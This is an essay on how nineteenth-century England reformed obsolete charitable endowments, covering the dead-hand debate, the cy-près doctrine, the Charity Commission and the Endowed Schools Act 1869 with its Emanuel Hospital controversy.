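# Victorian reform of obsolete charitable endowments as a precedent for correcting institutional lock-in

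## Why old endowments could not be changed, and the dispute over founders' wishes

An endowment is property given permanently to support a stated purpose, and its managers can usually spend only the income. By the nineteenth century England had tens of thousands of endowments, which paid for schools, almshouses, apprenticeships and gifts to the poor. Many still followed instructions written two or three hundred years earlier by their founders, the people who gave the property. From the 1850s Parliament tried to make those instructions easier to change. It created a Charity Commission with fairly weak powers in 1853, then an Endowed Schools Commission with strong ones in 1869, which it abolished after five years. These experiments reflected an argument about whether a founder's wishes should be obeyed after the founder's death, and for how long.

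Critics called the founder's continuing control the "dead hand". Alexander explains in *The Dead Hand and the Law of Trusts in the Nineteenth Century* (1985) that the phrase had changed its meaning. It originally referred to the hand of a religious corporation, which never died and so kept the land it received. Victorian writers used it for any settlement of property, charitable or private, that kept the property from public use.

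### How a charity could last for ever

Most endowments took the form of a charitable trust, in which trustees hold property and must use it for a charitable purpose. English law limited private owners' power to control property after their deaths. The rule against perpetuities required a future interest in property to take effect, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive at the time of the gift. A landowner could leave an estate to a daughter for life and then to her first child to reach 21, but could not fix the line of descent for the next two centuries.

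Charities escaped this limit because of who benefits from them. A private trust has identifiable beneficiaries, who can end the trust and take the property once they are all adults and all agree. A charity must benefit people whom nobody can list in advance. *Character And Characteristics Of Charitable Uses* gives the example of a gift to ten poor curates chosen by the Bishop of London, which English lawyers would not call charitable because the ten can be identified. A gift to "the poor of the parish" is charitable, but no group of living people can agree to release the trustees on behalf of all the parish's present and future poor.

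The law allowed charitable endowments to be permanent because they benefited the public, but it considered that benefit mainly when they were founded. Mealing's *The British Charity Commission and the Cy-pres Doctrine, 1853-94* quotes an example from the period of a purpose that a court would have refused to uphold, "an almshouse for the kind treatment of scorpions". Once a purpose was accepted, public benefit carried little weight against the founder's directions. A judge in 1855 held that the court's job was to carry out the founder's expressed intentions so far as they were lawful, not to choose the use that would do the most good. The doctrine of cy-près let a court replace a failed purpose with a similar one, but a purpose could be pointless for decades without legally failing.

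### What the inquiries found

Henry Brougham, a Whig lawyer and politician, began the first systematic attempt to find out what these charities were doing after he came across misused school endowments while investigating the education of the poor. In 1818 Parliament appointed commissioners to inquire into educational charities, and the next year it extended the inquiry to most other charities. Successive commissions worked through the country until 1837. The commissioners could expose a bad trust but had no power to change its terms. A select committee recommended a permanent body in 1835, but several bills failed before the Act of 1853 passed.

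Exposure changed so little because the typical small charity effectively could not afford a legal remedy. The 1850 count that Mealing cites covered 28,840 charitable trusts, and nearly four in five of them (22,760) had an annual income below £30. An application to Chancery, the court that supervised trusts, cost about £50 on average. A full suit could last ten years and use up the entire capital of most of the trusts counted. The alternative was a private Act of Parliament, which cost at least £600, or twenty years' income for a trust with £30 a year. Going to court could also be hard to undo. The Preston Hospital applied to Chancery in 1720, and court officers took charge of its income during the case. They still held it in 1876, at a cost to the hospital of about £100 a year.

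Small endowments were substantial in total. In 1877 the Charity Commission reported that trusts for doles, the customary handouts to the poor of a parish, had an income of £383,029 a year, making them the third largest category. Apprenticeship funds, which reformers also thought outdated, had more than twice the endowment of Nonconformist chapels. How far the dole figure measures obsolescence depends on whether regular handouts turned working people into paupers, as nearly every reformer believed, though the recipients may well have disagreed.

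### Lock-in and drift

An old endowment could go wrong in two ways. One was lock-in, where an institution's purposes or values have become very hard to change. The other was institutional drift, where an institution gradually departs from its stated purpose without an authorised decision to change it. Mealing gives a Victorian case of each, though the lock-in case is a mixture of the two.

The Griffith Amerideth Charity in Exeter was founded in 1556 to buy shrouds for prisoners executed in the city. By the nineteenth century there were few such prisoners, so the charity was legally locked into a need that had almost vanished. Its trustees had begun buying petticoats for old women instead, which most people would say was a better use of the money. They could probably have changed the purpose through cy-près, but they never asked for permission, and they were aggrieved when the public officials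 who held the charity's investments withheld the dividends.

In the other case, a bricklayer set up a foundation for his own class, and its trustees turned it into an aristocratic school. The original purpose could still be served, since there were still plenty of bricklayers with children, but the people who lost the benefit were the ones least able to pay for a Chancery suit. The legal writer Courtney Kenny used the case to show that trustees could distort a founder's intentions with impunity.

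The two cases together show that strict law did not guarantee fidelity to a founder's wishes. English law was strict about a founder's words but weak at enforcing them, so it could produce both problems at once. Remedying lock-in simply by giving trustees more freedom would have helped the Exeter fund but not the bricklayers.

### From Turgot to Mill

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later finance minister to Louis XVI, had seen both problems a century earlier. In his article on foundations, published in the French *Encyclopédie* in 1757, he concedes a point to the founder and then raises a more fundamental objection.

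Turgot argued first that founders rarely understand the ill they want to cure, and that their gifts can make it worse. His evidence was that poverty seemed most widespread in the parts of Spain and Italy where free relief was most abundant. This is weak evidence, since the poverty might equally have prompted the relief. He then argued that even a well-chosen foundation will decay, because zeal does not pass from one generation of managers to the next. Inspectors will not prevent this, in his view, because they too grow idle or take a share of the spoils, and so need inspecting themselves. Inflation also harms foundations, and Turgot described hospitals that responded to a fall in income by removing beds and keeping the chaplains.

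He then supposes that the founder has somehow prevented all this, and argues that the foundation's permanence would itself be a fault, because needs change. Europe was still full of leper hospitals although leprosy had almost disappeared. Such places outlived their use because some people profited from them and everyone else was slow to notice and slower to agree on what to do with the property.

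In the terms used above, Turgot's second objection is drift and his third is lock-in, and precautions against one cause the other. He proposed replacing perpetual foundations with voluntary associations, which could raise subscriptions for a particular need, spend them under the subscribers' eyes, and stop when the need ended. He held that the government had an "incontestable right" to redirect or suppress existing foundations. He compared them to tombstones, writing that if every person who ever lived had kept one, people would have had to pull them down to find land to farm.

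John Stuart Mill took up the argument in an 1833 article on state interference with corporation and church property. According to *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), an essay critical of this tradition, Mill openly generalised the old case for seizing Catholic endowments and applied it to the Church of England, which could hardly object to the principle because it held much formerly Catholic property. He still defended endowments, provided later generations could put them to new uses.

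By 1869 Mill thought that side had won, and he was more worried about its allies. In January of that year J. G. Fitch, who had investigated endowed schools at first hand, proposed in *Fraser's Magazine* that the law should forbid gifts of money to public objects except through a recognised body under public control. Fitch argued that education and poor relief needed organisation, fixed principles and periodic readjustment by the nation in Parliament. He objected to private direction of public business, and the age of a founder's instructions hardly mattered to his argument.

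Mill replied in the *Fortnightly Review* in April. He argued that Fitch's reasoning would equally stop a living person from opening a school with their own money, and would end by giving the parliamentary majority a monopoly over education and charity. Improvement needed "variety, not uniformity". An endowment let an unpopular idea survive long enough for people to judge it by results, and minorities needed that protection most. Mill's example was a recent bequest for a hospital to treat sick animals, which the newspapers had mocked but he thought would be highly useful to medicine as well as to the animals. If gifts were valid only when the majority approved of them, nobody would ever try such a thing.

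This defence has a time limit, because an experiment ends. Mill wanted the founder's directions to hold for as long as a person could reasonably foresee circumstances, after which the state could modify the purpose or change it entirely. The new purpose had to be permanent too, so that a government short of money would not be tempted to raid the fund. Before the term expired, the state could intervene only against a clear public mischief. Doles were his main example, and even there he wanted the money to keep helping the same sort of people, perhaps through a school for their children.

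Mill also answered Robert Lowe, a Liberal politician who wanted to end permanent endowments for education because they let endowed schools undercut private ones. Mill mainly replied that competition works badly when customers cannot judge the product. Most parents could not judge a school, he argued, and good endowed schools would give them a standard of comparison. He added that endowed schools were too few to set the general price of schooling. The unsigned article *Mr Mill on Endowments* in The Spectator, a London weekly, backed him on the first point but called the second a bad answer, because a school with free buildings and a guaranteed minimum salary for its head could obviously charge less.

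### Hobhouse, Kenny and the question of how long

Arthur Hobhouse, a barrister who had served as an Endowed Schools commissioner, went further than Mill and attacked him for stopping short. He thought reverence for founders was itself a mistake and the basis of bad law, whereas Mill thought founders' wishes had real authority for a limited time. Hobhouse complained that English law on foundations considered the dead founder and not the living public, and he wanted public interest to be the explicit test of what a charity might do. *The Dead Hand* (1880) collected his addresses, most of them first given to the Social Science Association. The Spectator's reviewer suspected that he put the case a little too strongly, but welcomed it because nobody in England was likely to undervalue a founder's will any time soon.

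Kenny's prize-winning book on the same law appeared at about the same time and is cooler in tone. The notice in The Spectator's *Current Literature* called him no revolutionist, since he accepted endowments in general but would have abolished certain kinds, such as doles. His more original point was that the "motive power" for reform had to come from the localities. He thought a central authority in London was good for supervision but warned against relying on it to start reforms. Hobhouse agreed with him on this, despite being bold about founders.

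Most of these writers accepted some period during which the founder's word should hold, and they differed widely over its length.

| Proposer | Date | Time before revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Cranworth's original charity bill | 1853 | 60 years, if the trust was doing little or no good |
| Robert Lowe | 1868 | 21 years |
| Vice-Chancellor Wood, a senior Chancery judge | 1868 | 21 years after a life |
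| W. E. Forster's Endowed Schools Bill | 1869 | 30 years |
| The Spectator | 1869 | 30 to 40 years |
| John Stuart Mill | 1869 | 50 to 100 years |

Wood's formula, which is close to the private rule against perpetuities, would have removed the charities' special privilege and left founders with roughly the same powers as other owners. Mill's longer term follows from his interest in unpopular ideas, which need time to win people over. The writer in The Spectator replied that a single generation is enough to show whether a scheme suits its time and place, and that a century is a long time to put up with silly ones. These are guesses about human foresight. Mill acknowledged this and declined to choose between fifty years and a hundred, or to say whether every kind of endowment should have the same term.

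### Do the dead have any right to bind the living?

The unqualified claim that the dead have no rights goes too far, because it would cancel ordinary wills along with ancient charities. Lam, a present-day philosopher, observes that people who would never give the dead a vote still let them direct trillions of dollars in the United States economy. Alexander thinks the problem has no neutral solution, because giver and recipient are both entitled to dispose of property freely, and a condition on a gift increases the giver's freedom by reducing the recipient's. A time limit on such conditions is a compromise, and its length is a political choice.

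Defenders of founders replied that people would stop giving if later generations could undo their gifts. Hobhouse's reviewer in The Spectator thought the Reformation had disproved this, because it began with wholesale attacks on endowments and ended with many new ones. The example shows that interference need not stop giving, but it is weaker evidence that donors do not care about security. The later givers had new religious causes to support and, from 1601, a statute that set up commissions to investigate the misuse of charitable gifts. They may have given because they expected the law to protect them. Mill's fixed term addresses the worry better, since donors would know in advance how long the promise lasted. It would not satisfy donors who wanted to be obeyed for ever, but Mill was content to accept that.

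Changing an endowment also raised the question of who would gain the power that the dead founder lost. *Perpetual Foundations* argues that Mill's real opponents in 1833 were living clergymen who depended on church funds, and that a power to reorganise endowments is a power over every independent institution that has one, including universities. The opposition to Cranworth's bill in 1853 supports this argument. According to Mealing, the existing institutions that attacked the bill included the livery companies of the City of London, the Society for the Propagation of the Gospel and the bishop of London. Turgot had answered the concern by denying that private bodies had any rights against the state, but accepting that answer requires a great deal of trust in the state.

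Reformers had a better argument from charity law. The law allowed charities to last forever, a privilege it refused to everyone else. It did so for the public's benefit, so the public could fairly attach conditions. This justifies some outside control over trustees, but it does not show that a government department should choose an endowment's new purpose. Leaving the choice to the trustees was no safer, as the case of the bricklayer's school shows. The people with most at stake, the parish poor or the bricklayers' children, had no representative among the trustees or in the department.

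## Changing a charity's purpose through the courts and the Charity Commission

In 1850 only Parliament and the Court of Chancery could give a charity a new purpose. Parliament could do so by private Act, which few charities could afford, and Chancery could do so through cy-près, within narrow limits. Reformers spent the next thirty years trying to move this power to a public body that was cheaper than Chancery and freer to depart from the founder's instructions. They got a cheaper body fairly quickly, but it had very little of the freedom they wanted.

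### How cy-près worked

The phrase "cy-près" is Norman French, and Victorian judges read it as "as near as possible". Lewison (2023), in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*, a Court of Appeal judgment that reviews the doctrine's history, lists three situations in which Chancery would apply it: the purpose was impossible when the gift took effect, it became impossible later, or it needed only part of the money. Chancery would not change a purpose merely because it was wasteful or old-fashioned.

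If the purpose had failed at the outset, the court also asked whether the donor had meant to give to charity in general or only to this one object. For example, when a will left money to a hospital that had closed before the testator died, the money went to the heirs if the testator had meant it only for that hospital. If the will showed a wider charitable intention, the court kept the money for charity and looked for a substitute. *Changing the purpose of gifts*, a Canadian account of the doctrine, explains that courts did not ask this about a charity that had already begun its work, because by then the heirs had lost their claim.

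Someone then had to apply, because Chancery did not start cases itself. Under a simplified procedure that Parliament set up in 1853, the applicant could be the attorney general, a trustee, anyone with an interest in the charity, or any two inhabitants of the place it served.

Finally, the judge approved a scheme, the document that set out the new purpose, which had to stay close to the old one. In 1854 a judge refused to let almshouse money pay for hospital treatment. In 1873 another judge refused to let a fund for freeing imprisoned debtors be used for a school for convicts' children, partly because he found no sign that the donors had wanted to support education.

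The doctrine was this strict because judges had developed it to save charitable gifts. An ordinary bequest in vague terms was void, but the law made an exception for charitable ones, so judges needed a rule for working out what the donor had meant. They used the same rule to rescue gifts whose directions were clear but illegal. As Mealing puts it, cy-près arose "to save bequests from ambiguity". Reformers wanted to use it against pointless purposes to protect the public from bequests, which it was not designed to do.

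Judges did sometimes stretch the rule when a surplus became embarrassing. Thomas Betton had left half the income of his estate to ransom British slaves from the Turks, and by 1844 it brought in £3,500 a year with no slaves to ransom. The court gave the money to Church of England schools anywhere in the country. Lord Cottenham reasoned that the nearest available purpose might bear no resemblance to the original if nothing nearer existed. Mrs Ashton's charity in Dunstable had £6,000 a year by 1859, but her will gave only £6 a year to each of its six almswomen. The court put the surplus into a school, reasoning that she could never have intended so much money for so few women. Mealing regards both cases as most unusual, but the reasoning in Ashton's case spread. In the 1860s judges began to accept that a change of circumstances could justify a new purpose before the old one had become impossible.

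### The Campden Charities case

The fullest test of that idea came from Kensington. In 1643 Lady Campden left money to buy land worth £10 a year. Half the income was for the poorest people of good character in the parish, who were to receive it twice a year in the church or its porch. The other half was to apprentice at least one poor boy. Kensington was a village then, but by 1880 it was a rich and crowded suburb of London. The income had grown to £3,600 a year according to Mealing, though the summary in the law report gives it only as more than £2,000.

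The Charity Commission, which by then shared Chancery's cy-près power, made a scheme that combined Lady Campden's gift with two other bequests and divided the income among eight uses. Four of them helped the poor directly or taught them a trade: relief in sudden distress, subscriptions to hospitals and dispensaries, annuities for needy long-term residents, and apprenticeships. The other four were educational and supported children at elementary schools, paid pupils to stay on past eleven, funded scholarships to higher places of education, and provided lectures and evening classes. About half the money went to education. Some parishioners objected that Lady Campden had left her money to relieve the poor, and that Kensington still had plenty of deserving poor people who would take it in the old way.

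Vice-Chancellor Hall agreed with them in 1880. Lord Campden's separate bequest was for "the good and benefit of the poor", and Hall thought some of that could go to education. Lady Campden's bequest was more specific. Hall thought half of its income still had to go to apprenticeship, because nobody had shown that apprenticeship was injurious or illegal, though it might be old-fashioned.

The Court of Appeal reversed Hall's decision on 24 May 1881. Sir George Jessel, the Master of the Rolls, held that the court could act whenever it was "no longer possible beneficially to apply" the property exactly as the founder had directed. Hall's test protected any practicable purpose that did no harm, but the word "beneficially" in Jessel's test required the purpose to do some good as well.

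Lord Justice James went further in a concurring judgment. The parishioners had argued in effect that the existing use was more cy-près than the Commission's. James answered that on the question of jurisdiction there was "no such thing as more or less cy-près". Once the original purpose no longer had to be followed, the Commission could choose whichever qualifying purpose it judged best. Mealing reads this as translating cy-près as "near enough". James also argued that most of Kensington's poor no longer wanted apprenticeships for their children, so following the letter of the gift would exclude the people Lady Campden had in mind and defeat its spirit.

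That is a good argument about the apprenticeship half. It is much weaker for the half that paid cash to the poorest, because Kensington still had poor people who wanted money. Respectable opinion about handouts, however, had changed. Jessel mentioned that "men's ideas have changed", and fifteen years earlier another judge had declared it settled "by common consent" that nothing did more harm to a parish than regular payments to its poor. The courts had allowed public benefit to count in cy-près decisions, but mostly by preferring schools to doles, and they presented this as what a sensible founder would have wanted.

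The wider test did not last. The Commission carefully avoided appeals, so few later cases built on Jessel's judgment. In the Weir Hospital case of 1910, a new Master of the Rolls, Cozens-Hardy, ruled that the case for cy-près "cannot be manufactured" and must arise from necessity. He still allowed a court to pick the most beneficial of several permissible purposes, but Mealing treats the decision as the end of the test's widening.

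### What Cranworth asked for and what Parliament passed

Lord Cranworth, the Lord Chancellor, had tried to bypass cy-près in 1853. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports his speech to the House of Lords on 3 May. One of his examples was Jarvis's Charity, near the Radnorshire border, which had £3,000 or £4,000 a year to spend on food, drink and medicine for the poor of one village. Its terms forbade the trustees to spend anything on building. People moved in from the surrounding villages to share the money, and Cranworth described the vice that followed as "frightful". Chancery could not change the charity's purpose, because the trustees were still able to carry out the founder's directions. It could only let them ask Parliament for permission to build schools.

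Cranworth's bill would have created a board with power to change a charity's purpose in four cases:

- the purpose had wholly failed;
- the purpose was still possible but defeated the founder's probable intention, or encouraged pauperism or immorality;
- two or more charities with similar purposes were each too poor to do much, and could do more together;
- the charity was over sixty years old and its results were totally inadequate to the money spent.

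Under Cranworth's bill, a new scheme would become law if the trustees agreed with the board and neither House of Parliament objected within three months. Without the trustees' agreement, it would need an Act. Mealing says that this amounted to delegated legislative authority and would have removed the limits of cy-près. But it would have removed them only for charities whose trustees wanted to change. Trustees who wanted to keep an obsolete purpose would have had as much protection under the bill as under the Act that eventually passed.

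Even so, the Lords thought it too much. Lord St Leonards, a former Lord Chancellor, said that nobody in the country had ever held such powers. Cranworth wanted ministers on the board, but St Leonards expected them either to turn every case into a party question or to leave the work to two barristers. A select committee replaced the ministers with independent commissioners. In the Commons in August, according to Hansard, J. W. Henley tried to stop the new body from starting schemes on its own information. The former attorney general Sir Frederic Thesiger supported him, calling the power an "arbitrary authority", but the amendment failed.

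| | Cranworth's bill | Charitable Trusts Act 1853 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Cabinet ministers and privy councillors, with two legal inspectors | Independent commissioners, one of them an MP |
| When a scheme could go beyond cy-près | The four cases above | Whenever the Commission thought it desirable and the courts could not or might not be able to make it |
| If the trustees agreed | Law after three months unless either House objected | Needed its own Act |
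| If the trustees objected | Needed its own Act | Needed its own Act |

The Commission could still send inspectors to inquire into a charity, and it advised trustees free of charge, with legal protection for those who followed the advice. Normally, only the attorney general could sue over a charity's affairs without the Commission's certificate. In its first full year, the Commission received more than 1,100 applications.

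### Why parliamentary schemes failed

For any scheme that went beyond cy-près, the Commission had to publish a draft, allow a month for objections, and certify the final version in its annual report to Parliament. The government could then introduce a bill. Only eighteen such bills passed in sixteen years, when the country had roughly 40,000 charitable trusts.

Robert Lowe gave the simplest explanation of why the Commission's bills failed. If a single member objected to the details, the House faced one person's word against another's, did not like to decide, and let the bill drop. Almost any change offended some local interest, and members had to consider their constituents. The commissioner who sat in Parliament might have defended the schemes, but he rarely attended the Commission's board and was not responsible for its bills.

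The bills that members did examine had odd outcomes. One for Etwall Hospital passed only after its promoters dropped a clause extending the area the hospital served, which left £3,000 a year to 58 labourers. A committee rewrote the scheme for Tancred's Charity to follow the original bequest more closely, and Parliament then rejected it as too narrow. In 1857 the Commons sent the Magdalen Hospital scheme to Chancery, although Chancery had sent a similar case to Parliament. After that the Commission avoided disputed cases, and the total still came to only eighteen.

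This was a failure of procedure more than of principle. Parliament never decided that obsolete purposes deserved protection, but it kept the decision to change them for itself and had neither the time nor any particular reason to make it. Under the Act, a scheme failed if Parliament did nothing, whereas Cranworth's three-month rule would have let it take effect, at least where the trustees consented.

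### The Charitable Trusts Act 1860

By 1860 the Commission wanted Parliament to relax the cy-près doctrine, but it got a share of Chancery's existing power instead. The 1860 Act let it make schemes, appoint and remove trustees, and transfer property, much as a Chancery judge could in chambers. It could use these powers only when someone applied.

The Charity Commission could change the purpose of a charity with an income of £50 a year or more only if a majority of its trustees applied. For smaller charities, one trustee or any two local inhabitants could apply. The Commission had to give a month's public notice and consider objections, and opponents then had three months to appeal to Chancery. Lord Campbell's original bill would only have let trustees object in writing, but Parliament gave them a veto.

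About nine in ten charities fell below the £50 line, so the veto covered only a small share. But these were the richest charities, and the rule also made it harder to merge a large local charity with several small ones. Appeals were a problem for charities of every size. The Commission would not make a scheme that somebody was likely to challenge, because the cost of defending it could ruin the charity.

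Another clause, as printed in *The Charitable Trusts Acts, 1853 to 1894*, the Charity Commission's own edition of the statutes, bars the Commission from any case that it "may consider more fit" for a court because of its "contentious character" or for other reasons. Jessel's predecessor read this as a ban on contentious cases. Jessel held in 1873 that it merely allowed the Commission to decline them, and in the Campden case he added that a court should leave the Commission's schemes alone unless they broke a rule of law or caused a gross miscarriage of justice. These rulings gave the Commission considerable legal deference, but it made little use of it, and its chief commissioner later disclaimed any wish to settle controversial schemes.

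In the first ten years of the 1860 Act, the Commission made 3,056 orders, while Chancery received 90 charity applications and the county courts eight. The great majority of both the orders and the court applications appointed or removed trustees or transferred property, and left the charity's purpose unchanged. The Commission also had some influence over how many cases reached the courts. The figures are therefore good evidence that trustees wanted a cheap and simple service, but weak evidence of how many obsolete purposes the Commission or the courts replaced. When the Commission reviewed its growth in 1884, the stock it held for charities had risen by 168 per cent and the number of schemes by only 35 per cent.

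Parliament had meanwhile created far stronger powers over school endowments. It transferred these powers to the Charity Commission in 1874 but would not extend them to charities in general. On the day Jessel gave his judgment in 1881, the House of Lords removed the main provisions of a bill to widen the Commission's powers. Lord Salisbury called the bill "a gigantic scheme of centralization". A second attempt failed in 1883.

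### Cy-près since 1960

Parliament finally relaxed the test with section 13 of the Charities Act 1960, which allowed a purpose to be changed even if it could still be carried out. It was enough, for example, that other bodies now provided adequately for the need, that several funds would work better together, or that the purpose had ceased to be a "suitable and effective" use of the property, having regard to the spirit of the gift. Lewison suggests that this last phrase may go back to James's judgment in the Campden case. The list covers most of what Cranworth had asked for 107 years earlier.

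The 1960 Act also put trustees under a duty to seek a new purpose when the old one had failed. If they unreasonably refused, the Commission could ask a minister to refer the case to it, but it could then change the purpose only if the charity was at least forty years old. This rule brought the Victorian idea of a fixed term for founders' wishes into law in a limited form, by protecting newer charities from compulsory change.

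The Charities Act 2006 required courts to weigh present social and economic conditions as well as the spirit of the gift. It also set out for the first time how to choose a replacement purpose. Under the Charities Act 2011, which now contains these rules, the court or the Commission must consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of a purpose close to the old one, and the need for a purpose that is suitable and effective today. Since 2022 trustees have been able to redirect the proceeds of a failed fund-raising appeal by their own resolution, but they need the Commission's consent if the proceeds exceed £1,000.

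In 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired banker, anonymously gave about £500,000 to create the National Fund, which was to accumulate until it could, alone or with other money, pay off the national debt. In 2020 the High Court ruled that this purpose had failed because the chance of the fund ever growing large enough was "vanishingly small". By January 2022 the fund held about £600 million, and the debt was £2,278 billion. For the new purpose, the attorney general wanted to put the money towards the debt at once, while the trustee wanted to spend it on general charitable purposes across the United Kingdom.

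In *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd*, Zacaroli (2022) chose the attorney general's scheme. According to expert evidence, the scheme would save £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to cut the main rate of value added tax from 20 to 19.9997 per cent. The national debt was growing by about £183 billion that year, so the gift would offset a little over a day's increase. Zacaroli accepted that the need for an effective purpose favoured the trustee, but held that the spirit of the gift and closeness to the original purpose together outweighed it. Farrer had wanted to free the country from debt, and his deed already allowed part of the fund to reduce the debt in a national emergency.

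The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in November 2023. Lewison doubted some of the reasoning, and thought there would be "much to be said" for the trustee's point about effectiveness if the court were considering it in the abstract. But the law required judges to find an appropriate purpose for this particular gift, rather than the best use of £600 million.

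## The Endowed Schools Act 1869: power to rewrite a foundation

In 1869 Parliament granted a stronger power than the one it had refused Cranworth in 1853, but only over school endowments. The case for it came from the Schools Inquiry Commission, usually called the Taunton Commission after its chairman, the Liberal politician Lord Taunton. The government had appointed the commission in 1864 as the last of three inquiries into education, each concerned with a different social class. It dealt with the schools between the elementary schools of the poor and great public schools such as Eton.

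The Schools Inquiry Commission's *Taunton Report* (1868) found that the country's roughly 800 endowed grammar schools no longer matched the distribution of the population, varied greatly in quality and did very little for girls. *Endowed Schools*, an 1862 article in the English Woman's Journal, reported 31,528 boys and 3,374 girls at the grammar schools it listed, and put the income of endowed schools at about £400,000 a year. The Spectator called the whole system "a rank wilderness of overgrown and wasted endowments", with no division of labour between schools.

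Taunton and his colleagues wanted to turn this collection into a planned system of secondary schools. Pupils would normally pay fees, with free places awarded on merit. Provincial boards of local people would carry out the reform. Parliament took up the plan but replaced the boards with at most three commissioners in London.

The preamble to the *Endowed Schools Act 1869* describes the aim as fulfilling the founders' "main designs" by "putting a liberal education within the reach of children of all classes". Many founders had wanted to help only the poor of one place, so this wording attributed the reformers' purpose to them.

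### What the commissioners could do

The first commissioners were Lord Lyttelton, Arthur Hobhouse and Canon Robinson. Hobhouse's low opinion of founders was already public. Lyttelton had said that if he and Hobhouse did what they thought their duty, "the pious Founders would go to the wall". According to Hansard, he added that school managers might have some cause to complain of being put under people with such pronounced views.

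The Act gave them four main powers:

- Section 9 let them replace the trusts of an educational endowment with new ones, in whatever way would best advance the education of boys and girls. They could also merge endowments or divide one.
- Section 10 let them alter, remove or replace a governing body.
- Section 12 told them to extend the benefits of endowments to girls "so far as conveniently may be".
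- Section 30 let them turn certain other charities over to education if the governing body consented. These included doles, marriage portions, loans, apprenticeship fees and the ransom of captives, and also any purpose that had failed or become insignificant beside the size of the fund.

Section 9 removed the limits of cy-près for schools, but the trustees of doles kept a veto, and many did not want to give up control. In 1873 an MP told the Commons about seventeen parishes in the City of London that had an average of 181 inhabitants each and charitable endowments of £1,291 a year. None had asked the commissioners for a scheme under section 30.

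### How a scheme became law

1. The commissioners drafted a scheme and sent it to the governors and the head teacher. Governors with more than £1,000 a year could submit a plan of their own first, and the commissioners had to consider it.
2. For three months anyone could object in writing, and the governors could propose an alternative. The commissioners could then hold a local inquiry.
3. The commissioners sent a final version to the Committee of Council on Education, the government's education department, which could approve or reject it.
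4. For two months after approval, the governors or anyone directly affected could petition the Queen in Council. Members of the Privy Council heard the petition, but only on limited grounds, such as a failure to compensate someone or a breach of the Act.
5. The scheme lay before Parliament for forty days. Either House could stop all or part of it by an address to the Queen.
6. If neither did, an Order in Council gave the scheme the force of an Act. No court could question its validity afterwards.

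Unlike the Charity Commission's parliamentary schemes, schemes under the 1869 Act took effect if Parliament did nothing, and the governors' refusal could not stop them. The procedure's weakness was that neither the education department nor Parliament could reword a scheme. Lyttelton complained that a defeat on one point sent the whole plan back for at least a year.

### What the commissioners could not touch

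The commissioners needed the governors' consent to interfere with any endowment less than fifty years old. W. E. Forster, the minister in charge of the bill, had proposed thirty years, but a Commons committee raised this to fifty. An endowment's age was measured at the Act's commencement, so the cutoff was fixed at August 1819. A gift made in 1830 would still be protected by this rule in 1880, whereas under Mill's plan every endowment would eventually have reached the end of its term.

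Schemes also had to protect or compensate people with an existing personal stake. These included pupils already on a foundation, scholarship holders, long-serving teachers, and governors who were paid or owned a right of patronage they could sell.

The Act gave religious foundations separate protection. If a founder had expressly required pupils to learn the doctrines of one church, and the school had kept to that rule, the commissioners could not change its religious teaching without the governors' consent. In most other schools, the commissioners had to open the governing body to people of any religious opinion and allow teachers who were not clergymen. Parents could withdraw day pupils from religious lessons in either kind of school.

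People who lost a privilege, such as free schooling for the children of one parish, had the least protection. Section 11 required the commissioners to have "due regard" to the educational interests of these people. But only the governing body could petition the Queen on the ground that a scheme lacked such regard, and nobody could petition about an endowment of £100 a year or less. A poor family with no support among the governors could object in writing and hope that an MP took up the case.

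The power would also expire at the end of 1872, or at most a year later, unless Parliament renewed it. The commissioners therefore needed Parliament's goodwill while upsetting local interests all over the country.

### Emanuel Hospital, Westminster

They lost much of that goodwill over Emanuel Hospital, a charity run by the Lord Mayor and aldermen of the City of London. In the 1590s Lady Dacre had left the income of a Yorkshire manor to house twenty poor people and to bring up twenty children "in virtue and good and laudable arts". The manor had become far more valuable, and by the early 1870s the school was housing, feeding and teaching 64 children for free on an income of £2,000 to £2,500 a year. The aldermen took turns to nominate the pupils, who received only an elementary education.

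The aldermen submitted their own plan in January 1870. The commissioners replied that they could not go into its details before a wider inquiry, and in July they published a different plan. The Spectator, defending the commissioners' plan, pointed out that it left the almshouses alone. The plan merged the school with three other Westminster charities and assigned £15,000 to building a new boarding school. Boarders would pay up to £26 a year and day pupils up to £6, with some free places awarded on merit. Only three of the old governors would keep their seats.

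Lord Salisbury, a leading Conservative, attacked this scheme in the House of Lords on 30 June 1871. According to Hansard, he said that of 57 children then at the school, 23 were orphans. For the 28 whose parents' incomes he could find, the families had an average of sixpence a day to support each child. That is a little over £9 a year, or about a third of the proposed boarding fee. Salisbury also argued that any examination of seven-year-olds would favour parents who could afford teaching. Lord Cairns compared it to a hospital for consumptives that gave preference to patients with the healthiest lungs.

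Lyttelton replied that the four charities were educating 143 children between them and could educate 750 to 900. He did not accuse the aldermen of abuse, and said the Act did not require him to prove any. The Lords rejected the scheme by 64 votes to 56, and the Queen withheld her assent, according to Hansard.

Within days the commissioners announced that they would try again. Their second scheme gave people connected with the City 11 of the 21 seats on the new governing body, and gave the elected Westminster School Board a share in choosing the others. The aldermen petitioned the Privy Council, lost, and took their case to the Commons in May 1873, where Forster and Gladstone, the prime minister, defended the scheme. They gave these figures for the four charities together:

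| | Existing schools | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 92 boarders, 55 day pupils | Up to 300 boarders, 600 day pupils |
| Free places | At most 92 boarding, 55 day | 60 boarding, 120 day |
| Partly funded places | Not stated | 30 to 60 boarding, 80 day |
| Teaching | Elementary | Technical training in one day school; science, French and political economy in the other |
| Selection for free places | Nomination, at Emanuel by individual aldermen | Merit, including conduct |

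The total number of free places would rise, but the number of free boarding places would probably fall. A clever child at a Westminster elementary school stood to gain a good deal, while an orphan who needed somewhere to live would have had a worse chance than before. One MP warned that the money for free places depended on the new schools covering their costs, which nobody could guarantee.

Much of the debate was about what Lady Dacre had wanted. Gladstone argued that the aldermen had departed from her intentions, because her executors had reserved the twenty almshouse places for Westminster, Chelsea and Hayes, and since 1844 the governors had been admitting children from the much richer City. An alderman answered by quoting the government's Solicitor General, who had told the Privy Council that neither her will nor the charter favoured children from any particular parish. The aldermen's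 plan would have moved the school into the country, where Westminster children could hardly have attended as day pupils. The Commons voted 286 to 238 against blocking the scheme.

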